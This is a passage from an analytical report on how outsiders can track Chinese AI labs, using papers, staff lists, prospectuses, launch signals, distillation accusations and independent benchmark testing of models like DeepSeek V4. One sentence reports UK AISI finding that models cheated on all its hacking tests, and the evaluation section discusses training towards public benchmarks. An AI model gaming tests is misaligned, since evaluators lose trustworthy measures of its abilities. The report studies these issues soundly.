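Both studies came after DeepSeek's breakthrough. On the Hoover Institution's podcast, Zegart recalled watching the first press coverage and thinking "this can't possibly be the full story".

But an analyst could have used the same method earlier, because DeepSeek had published three of the papers by June 2024, with 86, 156 and 39 authors. Everyone in the later Key Team worked on the June paper, so a search for people named on all three would have produced between 31 and 39 names, nearly the same group. The June paper, which introduced a coding model, named four core contributors: Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. Seven months later, all four were among the 18 core contributors to R1.

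The analyst could have reported that DeepSeek had a stable core of researchers with respectable academic records, about half of whom had never worked outside China. That would have been a good reason to stop calling the company a hedge fund's side project, but not enough to predict R1. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek only with OpenAI, so their data can't show whether other Chinese labs had equally good teams. The June paper's contents were better evidence than its author list, since DeepSeek reported in it that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at coding.

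Author lists are more useful for following a lab over time. *DeepSeek-V4* uses asterisks to mark ten people who have left, including three of the 31 core researchers: Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo. Together with Luo's absence, this suggests DeepSeek lost about four of the 31 in the 15 months after R1 and kept the rest. The September list marks at least four more departures, including Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen, who had no asterisks in the V4 list. An outsider can therefore date those two departures to within a few months, but the lists don't show why people left or where they went.

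A longer author list doesn't necessarily mean a bigger staff. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in teams such as data annotation and compliance without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers.

### Original and borrowed methods

Chinese labs' technical reports often contain enough detail for outsiders to work out the main features of a model. DeepSeek reports that the larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a training compute of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's.

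Papers can also reveal the hardware a lab used, as DeepSeek's V3 paper did, and sometimes the useful paper comes from another group. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system. This is evidence that Huawei's machines can handle that kind of training, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to build V4.

An analyst can often separate a lab's own ideas from borrowed ones by following the citations. In V4, DeepSeek kept several designs from V3 and introduced two new ways to compress what the model stores about a long text. It took the Muon optimizer, a procedure for adjusting the weights during training, from outside researchers. The designs kept from V3 aren't all entirely DeepSeek's own either, since one of them, which trains the model to predict several tokens at once, builds on other groups' work.

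One of V4's methods shows that DeepSeek is doing more than copying. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. Other researchers had proposed "hyper-connections", which split this signal into several streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column in the grid of weights to add up to one, so that repeated mixing can't amplify the signal.

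The test has limits, since a lab can fail to credit a source. Leading American labs also publish so little that one of them may have found the same solution years earlier. The word "distillation" can also mislead a reader. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. Those specialists were DeepSeek's own models, so its description of this step is not an admission that it copied American ones.

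### Paper and patent counts

Counting papers is much less informative than reading them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutes have published over 840,000 works, by Zegart and Johnston's figures, while DeepSeek had published five papers by the time R1 shocked the markets. Ranking the two by output would have led observers to watch the academy instead of DeepSeek.

Counts of researchers have the same weakness. The latest count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026), sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and used AI tools to process the data. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%. Peking University also replaced Google as the top-ranked institution.

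Yet the best models in 2026 still came from American companies. Much of the research at NeurIPS has little to do with training a frontier model, and Google may have fallen in the count partly because companies now keep more of their work private. The count is better evidence of the supply of researchers. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years, which should make hiring easier for Chinese labs. South Korea kept 77% of its researchers, more than any country except the United States, so its labs may deserve more attention than they get.

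Patent counts are a worse guide to progress. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, counted more than 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023, about six times as many as from the United States. American labs still built the best models of those years. One of the most prolific applicants was Ping An, a Chinese insurance company.

### Company accounts

A company that wants to sell shares in Hong Kong has to publish a prospectus with several years of accounts, and it can face legal penalties if the figures are false. This makes a prospectus more reliable than a launch announcement. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax published theirs before they listed in January 2026.

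Zhipu reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue and four times what it spent in 2023. Roughly 70% of the 2024 total, about $215 million, went on computing services. That would have paid for nearly 40 training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. MiniMax reported research and development costs of about $189 million in 2024, about six times its revenue.

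These figures show that both companies could pay for serious experiments, which is hard to learn any other way. They also give some advance notice, since Z.ai released the much-praised GLM-5.2 about half a year after publishing its prospectus. But high spending doesn't guarantee a good model, and the accounts are already old when published, as with Z.ai's, which stopped at June 2025.

Moonshot has disclosed less. According to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors in July 2026 that its annual recurring revenue (regular income at the current rate, projected over a year) had reached $300 million in June. That is almost three times Z.ai's revenue for 2025, but the figures aren't comparable, because Z.ai's is its total sales for the year rather than a projection.

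Moonshot has since filed for a Hong Kong listing, according to a Chinese press report cited in The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The filing is confidential, and no public prospectus seems to have appeared by early December. Moonshot was also considering a Shanghai listing, partly because it needed cash, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026). A prospectus could show how much Moonshot spends on computing power, and perhaps how much of that it rents abroad.

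### Registers, job advertisements and military contracts

Companies in China generally have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The agency publishes a list of registered services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. The register is useful for finding companies that commercial databases miss. Observers can learn very little from it about the quality of a service, because the regulator mainly checks the content a service might produce. A lab can also train a strong model long before it has a service to register.

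Job advertisements can show what a lab plans to work on next. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's postings in May 2026 suggested a team building "harnesses", the software that turns a model into an agent, would be one of its core units. *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a month later the company was trying to "at least double the size of every department". The harness postings are the more useful signal because they pointed to a specific product. But both are only plans. A company may fail to fill the jobs, and may write its advertisements partly to impress investors and rivals.

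Chinese military procurement notices show what the armed forces are buying. In 2021, CSET searched about 66,000 purchasing records from the previous year and found 343 contracts for AI equipment, for uses such as autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis. These contracts were good evidence of military demand but a poor guide to the best labs, since a company can win a contract for drone software without being able to train a large language model. Civilian procurement notices have helped analysts trace restricted chips, but they rarely show how good a lab's models are.

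### Sources closing to foreigners

Some Chinese sources have become harder to use from abroad. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, the financial data company Wind stopped giving some foreign clients details of Chinese businesses. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had tightened access partly because of reports that American think tanks, including CSET, had based on open Chinese data. If so, analysts risk losing access to Chinese sources when they publish findings based on them.

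Other sources remain open. C4ADS used Chinese government procurement records that ran to January 2026, and DeepSeek still publishes its technical reports in English. But an open record can change after someone asks about it, as the Qingyang financing records did, so analysts who want others to be able to check their work need to save copies before asking about them.

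## Signs that a strong model is about to appear

Papers, staff lists and accounts can show that a lab is worth watching, but rarely when its next model will arrive. Shortly before a launch, labs leave more specific traces, often because they want other people's software to run the model from the first day and real users to find its faults.

### Traces of a coming launch

Most people can't run an open-weight model until the common software libraries support it, so labs often submit the necessary code publicly before release. Alibaba's engineers submitted code for Qwen3 to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, in late March 2025, about five weeks before Alibaba released the model. Readers of the code could tell that some versions would be mixtures of experts, but not how well the models would perform. The code also mentioned a 15-billion-parameter version that Alibaba never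 released.

Labs also test unfinished models under made-up names on public sites. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and two more with similar names followed in early May. On May 13 OpenAI launched GPT-4o and confirmed that one of the three had been a version of it. This gave people only a week or two of warning, but they could try the model and judge its quality.

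Observers can still get a model's maker wrong. Hunter Alpha was available on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many labs' models, without its maker's name. In March 2026 many developers took it for DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. About a week later Xiaomi, the phone maker, said it was a test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Arena's rankings have also misled people about quality. Meta tested 27 unnamed versions there before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. One that it had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version people could download ranked 32nd.

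A preview is an early version of a model that a lab releases under its own name, usually to claim a result before competitors do. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on November 20, 2024, 61 days before R1. Outsiders could test it, though it was not the full-strength model.

Prices are harder to interpret. A lab may charge less because it has found a cheaper way to run its models, or because it is desperate for customers. When DeepSeek launched V2 in May 2024, it charged 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens of input, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the saving came from a design that DeepSeek used again in V3, seven and a half months later. But Alibaba and Baidu also cut their prices within weeks of V2's launch. Baidu made two models free, yet none of its models made as strong an impression as V3 over the next year.

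Chinese companies often announce their plans on WeChat or to Chinese reporters. On February 14, 2025, Baidu said it would launch Ernie 4.5 in the coming months, and it did so 30 days later. The announcement was a good guide to the release date, but the model was unremarkable. Companies may also announce a model early to draw attention away from a competitor. Interconnects noted that Alibaba revealed the size of Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters, the weekend after Kimi K3 came out.

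Leaks are much less reliable than announcements. In February 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, by early May and now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek never released a model called R2, and it didn't release V4 until April 2026.

### What DeepSeek had shown by January 2025

In May 2023, Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business publication Waves that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, would build large language models and pursue AGI. Waves reported that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 advanced chips and that High-Flyer was one of them. A careful reader could have concluded that Liang had the money, chips and ambition to build a serious lab, but nobody could have known whether a team from finance would do it well. The "massive" office that Chinese media admired that year was weak evidence of a coming breakthrough,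 since it measured 1,950 square metres, according to The Cipher Brief.

V2, released in May 2024, was much better evidence because DeepSeek published the design. The model had 236 billion parameters, used 21 billion of them for each token and had trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what V3 would need. DeepSeek also reported that a new way of storing the text a model has already read cut the memory this takes by 93%. A reader could have concluded that the low price probably reflected real engineering, but not that the design would work as well in a bigger model.

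In July 2024, Liang told Waves that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to data, and said DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps. He also named mathematics and code as one of the company's three main research bets. His remarks were a good indication of DeepSeek's direction, but he gave no date or target. ChinaTalk published an English translation in late November, so people who couldn't read Chinese had eight weeks' notice instead of six months'.

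In August 2024, DeepSeek published a paper on its Fire-Flyer computing cluster, which linked 10,000 A100 chips for about half the cost of Nvidia's standard system. At 35% of their peak speed, those chips could do the calculations to train a model the size of V3 in about five weeks, so a reader could have concluded that DeepSeek had enough chips for one large training run. The V2 paper had also mentioned H800s, but outsiders couldn't tell how many DeepSeek had.

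On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, showing that it could build a reasoning model. The preview came only ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported higher scores than OpenAI's model on two mathematics benchmarks. It also promised to release the weights of the full model. This was the clearest warning of all, but outside observers still didn't know how large the full model would be, when it would come out, or whether it would be as good at anything besides mathematics.

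On December 26, 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a far stronger base for a reasoning model. Its technical report said that V3 had been trained partly on the outputs of a model from DeepSeek's "R1 series", so anyone who read the report closely knew that R1 existed in some form 25 days before its release. But according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, published a month later, V3 got only a muted reaction because attention had moved on to reasoning models.

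By the time R1 came out on January 20, 2025, a careful reader could reasonably have expected an open-weight reasoning model roughly as good as o1 within a few months. That reader could not have predicted the exact release date or the stock market panic.

Even after R1 came out, outsiders couldn't tell when work on it had begun. Second Thoughts guessed that DeepSeek hadn't started in earnest until OpenAI announced o1 in September, which would have left at most four months. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who pointed out that DeepSeek's 2024 papers already showed it working on reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Hendrycks was right, as DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, in a February 2024 paper on mathematics.

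### Similar signs from other labs

The signs that preceded DeepSeek's R1 look clearer in hindsight because we now know which lab to follow. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Kunlun Tech also presented reasoning models in November 2024. Moonshot released its k1.5 on the same day as R1, but the model got far less attention abroad. An observer who took every preview that November as a sign of an imminent shock would have been wrong about most of them.

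01.AI, the start-up of former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, shows how these signs can mislead. In October 2024 it released Yi-Lightning, which reached sixth place on Chatbot Arena and cost 0.99 yuan per million tokens. Lee said training it had taken only 2,000 chips and $3 million. An observer guessing that autumn whether 01.AI or DeepSeek would produce the next strong model could easily have picked 01.AI, which had the more famous founder and the higher ranking. In January 2025 Lee said the company would stop training the largest models.

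To find out how useful these signs are, someone would have to list every lab that showed them in 2024 and count how many released a notable model within a year, because looking only at DeepSeek makes every sign appear reliable.

### What rival labs can see

A company that sells access to its models has private records of each customer's requests, payment details and internet addresses. A lab collecting training data tends to send huge numbers of similar requests from many accounts at once, while ordinary customers' requests are much more varied.

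Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributed distillation attacks to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its next model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

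According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures. The table compares these with the February figures.

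| Lab | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
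| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are a fairer comparison. Either Alibaba's traffic grew enormously over the summer, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed in June. If Anthropic missed accounts, a lab's estimate of how much a competitor is copying can be several times too low even when the lab has full access to its own records.

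Each company also sees only the traffic to its own models. Lawfare reports that Google disclosed an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. DeepSeek's total at Anthropic in February may have been small because it was using other companies' models.

The requests a lab sends to other labs' models can be a useful clue to its own next model. Before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, Anthropic saw the company giving hacking exercises to another American lab's best model and using Claude to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking that Z.ai delayed releasing its weights.

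The volume of traffic is a much worse clue. Heavy traffic is evidence that a lab is training something, but not that the result will be good. Alibaba had by far the most traffic, yet it came last when Interconnects ranked eight leading labs by their best models in July. Moonshot came third and Z.ai fifth.

Outsiders usually learn of these signs too late to benefit much from them. Anthropic described Z.ai's activity four weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that dates DeepSeek's first campaigns to late 2024, just before R1 was released.

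### The accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distillation and of using banned chips. He alleged that the company had targeted Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale and had built an internal platform for distilling American models (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia's dates may make the interval slightly too short, since other accounts describe Fable 5 as Anthropic's flagship in June. His argument is still good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable. It is weaker against the narrower claim that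 Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of post-training, which could take only days.

Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers complained the White House had offered no evidence. Anthropic supplied some in September, but it supports the general accusation better than the specific one. In describing Moonshot's activity, Anthropic names Opus, an older and weaker family of models than Fable. It says the lab that tried to distil Fable was Z.ai, which gave up.

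The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor hacking scores are indirect evidence of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. That is plausible, but Moonshot could also have just concentrated on other skills. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some of UK AISI's hacking tests, although Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro must have learned those skills some other way, perhaps from another company's model or through Moonshot's own training.

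The accused companies have said very little. None of the three labs named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba didn't answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.

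China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the American agencies' advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

### How much distillation explains

The US intelligence advisory names the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They add that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost figure of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation.

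Nathan Lambert, the American AI researcher who writes Interconnects, disagrees. He wrote after K3's launch that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot had reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. A lab can't get a new model design by collecting Claude's answers. Lambert had also visited Moonshot and been impressed by the team.

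Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his February response to Anthropic on Interconnects, explains that what people now call distillation is mostly a kind of synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model. American labs use synthetic data too. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that open-weight models are now good enough to distil from, so a lab can do it without Claude or GPT. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, makes a similar case. It accepts that answers from frontier models give a lab a very good start in training a model to reason, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

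If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 230 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4, so distillation on this scale can't have replaced the training of a base model. But it could have made a real difference in post-training, which needs far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for the main round of supervised training that turned V3 into R1, and Moonshot had almost 30 times as many exchanges.

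Lambert therefore seems right that distillation isn't the main reason Chinese labs are close behind, but he may underrate how much time it saves them. He wrote about K3 within days of its launch, before Anthropic had published the larger figures. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. But Anthropic supports export controls and has used the distillation findings to defend them.

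### Ranking the signals

The ratings below are judgements based on the few cases above. They cover separately whether a new model is coming and whether it will be strong, two questions that observers often confuse.

| Signal | Lead time | Reliable sign of a launch? | Reliable sign of strength? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and technical papers | 5 to 20 months | No | Somewhat | Anyone, though some are only in Chinese |
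| Low prices | About 7 months | No | No | Anyone |
| Preview under the lab's own name | 2 months | Yes | Mostly | Anyone |
| Distillation traffic | Weeks to months | Somewhat | No | The company being copied |
| Code in public libraries | 5 weeks | Yes | No | Anyone who can read it |
| Company announcement | 1 month | Mostly | No | Anyone |
| Unnamed model on a public site | 1 to 2 weeks | Mostly | Somewhat | Anyone, but the maker is uncertain |

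An official preview is the best of these signs for most observers because they can test the model and still have weeks to prepare. Earlier signs are more useful for deciding which labs to watch. A lab can also skip all the later steps and launch without warning, so a month without signs doesn't show that no model is coming.

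## Testing a foreign model once it is released

Observers can test a model directly once it is released, but they can still measure it badly. Its score can vary by several points depending on the prompt, the tools and the number of tokens that testers allow it. CAISI's reports are a useful example of how testers work because they explain its method in some detail, most fully for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

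### Running the model properly

A tester needs either the model's weights or access to the developer's service. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the weights and avoided Z.ai's API. A developer can change the model behind an API without telling anyone, and can read the questions customers send, so a tester's questions may not stay private. ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, has a "semi-private" set, which means a few outside parties may already have seen the puzzles.

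Outside observers can run a released model themselves only if they have enough chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, holding the weights in memory would take at least 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

Testers also have to decide how precisely to store the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights instead of the original 16-bit ones because Z.ai seemed to serve users the 8-bit version. It also followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as the randomness of the answers and the amount of thinking. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any other model in CAISI's table on those tests.

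The next step is to reproduce a score that the developer has published. DeepSeek reported 90.1% for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and CAISI got 90%. A much lower score would have suggested a fault in CAISI's setup. But GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a matching score doesn't rule out a fault in how the model uses tools, and CAISI measured some of its widest gaps on tests that need tools.

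### Tools and budgets

For hacking and software tasks, CAISI puts every model into the same simple agent, which comes with Inspect, testing software that UK AISI created. The model thinks, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of budget. CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

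Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it again every time the model rereads it. Most agent tasks had a limit of 1 million weighted tokens. For example, a model would reach that limit if it wrote 400,000 tokens and read 1 million tokens of unique input, with rereading bringing its total input to 18.5 million.

These choices can change the result. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the limits changes both how capable a model looks and how fast the frontier seems to move. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI, which limited models to 500,000 weighted tokens, measured 74% and 79%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore appears only with CAISI's tools and budget. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than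 other testers', but it does not acknowledge that the difference might vary by model.

The same number of tokens also costs much more with some models than with others. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 attempts by V4 Pro for each one by Opus. Equal token budgets are reasonable for comparing the models' capabilities, but they understate what a cheap model can do for a given price.

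Scores can also be too high. UK AISI found that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability, so testers need to read the records of what a model did, not just count its successes.

### Choosing the tests and reporting the error

A tester who runs 20 benchmarks and then picks nine to report can make almost any model look good or bad. CAISI says it committed to its whole suite for V4 before seeing the results. The suite included two held-out benchmarks. One was the semi-private puzzle set of ARC-AGI-2, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating programs into other languages.

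Testers should also report the uncertainty in their scores. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and the older V4 Pro scored 43.8%, with a standard error of 5.4. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 2-point gap isn't evidence that either model is better. The 34-point gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is almost six times its standard error, so it can't plausibly be chance.

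### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, about a week after the model's launch. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, natural sciences, software engineering, hacking and abstract reasoning.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
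| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (held out) | Translating programs | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
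| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and 33 to 39 points behind it on the other three. Its hacking score is less certain than the rest because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the result for the full set.

The close mathematics scores don't show that V4 is as good as GPT-5.5 at mathematics. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one problem. The test has also become too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, OTIS-AIME scores ranged from 58% for DeepSeek's R1 to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. By May 2026, all four models in the table scored at least 90%.

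Other Chinese models had shown the same pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on SMT, another mathematics test, but scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking test, where GPT-5 scored 74%. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, covered V3.1 and two versions of R1. According to NIST, the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

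### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's claim to trail by "approximately 3 to 6 months" covers only reasoning tests, though most accounts suggest it is broader. On those tests, DeepSeek found V4 slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's figure of eight months combines all five domains, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. CAISI also compares its eight months with the two months implied by DeepSeek's benchmark scores, which makes the disagreement look bigger than a comparison with DeepSeek's stated 3 to 6 months would.

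DeepSeek also ran a private coding test, which CAISI's summary doesn't mention, using 30 tasks chosen from about 200 that more than 50 of its engineers had supplied. V4 solved 67% of them, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% and Opus 4.5 solved 70%. With 30 tasks, the gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 is one task. Opus 4.5 was five months old when V4 came out, so DeepSeek's private test implies a longer lag than its public ones. This is some of the best support for CAISI's view that the public scores overstate V4's ability.

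### Why the tests disagree

A lab may have trained its model towards public tests. The tasks are easy to download, and their answers often end up on websites that labs use as training data, which is called contamination. A lab can also train on thousands of similar problems without copying the test. Either practice can raise a public score without making the model equally good at unfamiliar tasks. V4's results look like an example, since it was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench.

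But GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost exactly the same as V4. Either OpenAI trained that model towards public tests to about the same extent, or PortBench is hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones. The second explanation is simpler. V4's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond also supports it, because that test is public and V4 was even further behind on it. These scores can't rule out some contamination in either model.

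A developer can also choose tests that suit its model. DeepSeek published 22 comparisons of V4 with three American and two Chinese models. V4 came first in only three of them and last in one, a test of very hard questions that models answer with the help of tools. So DeepSeek didn't hide every weakness, though it left out ARC-AGI-2. Even a lab that honestly reports the usual public tests will look close to the frontier if most strong models score about the same on them.

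CAISI's tests may instead favour American models. None of its five domains covers office work or writing in Chinese, and V4 seems to be good at both. DeepSeek gave 30 Chinese office tasks from 13 industries to V4 and Opus 4.6, and people compared the results without knowing which model had produced them. V4 won or tied 63% of the time. In everyday Chinese writing, it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63% of comparisons and lost 34%. DeepSeek chose the tasks, but it would not be surprising if a Chinese model were better at Chinese office work. CAISI's tests suit a government that worries about hacking and software, but they are too narrow to support a claim about "overall" capability.

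There is less reason to think that the tests favour models just for being American. V4 matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, on all eight tests for which CAISI had scores for both, including PortBench and the hacking puzzles.

V4 may also be worse at generalising to tasks unlike the ones it trained on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggested that open-weight models sometimes lack "a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. The comment was a response to AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short hacking tasks but by almost seven on a long simulated attack. V4 did worse still on the simulation, falling below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the hacking frontier itself. AISI was more cautious than Clark. It treated the simulations as weaker evidence because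 it had fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The difficulty of the tests probably explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. The tools and budgets explain some of it, at least on SWE-Bench Verified. Deliberate training towards public tests is plausible, but the scores can be explained without it.

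### Who checks the testers

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" but gave no example. One example is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's response to the first DeepSeek evaluation. He said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

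Outsiders can't check a private test run by an interested government. They can't read PortBench's tasks, judge whether the scoring is fair or run the test on a model of their own. CAISI says it fixed its suite of benchmarks beforehand and didn't select them based on results. This answers the charge that it picked unflattering results, though outsiders have to take its word for it. It doesn't address the suspicion that CAISI designed the tests or chose the domains with a result in mind. The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI has promised to publish would help more.

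CAISI also runs the two countries' models differently. It tests Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its private tasks pass through computers it doesn't control only when it tests American models. There is no evidence that an American lab has trained on these tasks, but a Chinese lab could reasonably ask whether one has.

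Readers can partly check CAISI's results against each other. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, but its own figures for four public tests suggest that V4 is better:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (December 2025 report) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026 report) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
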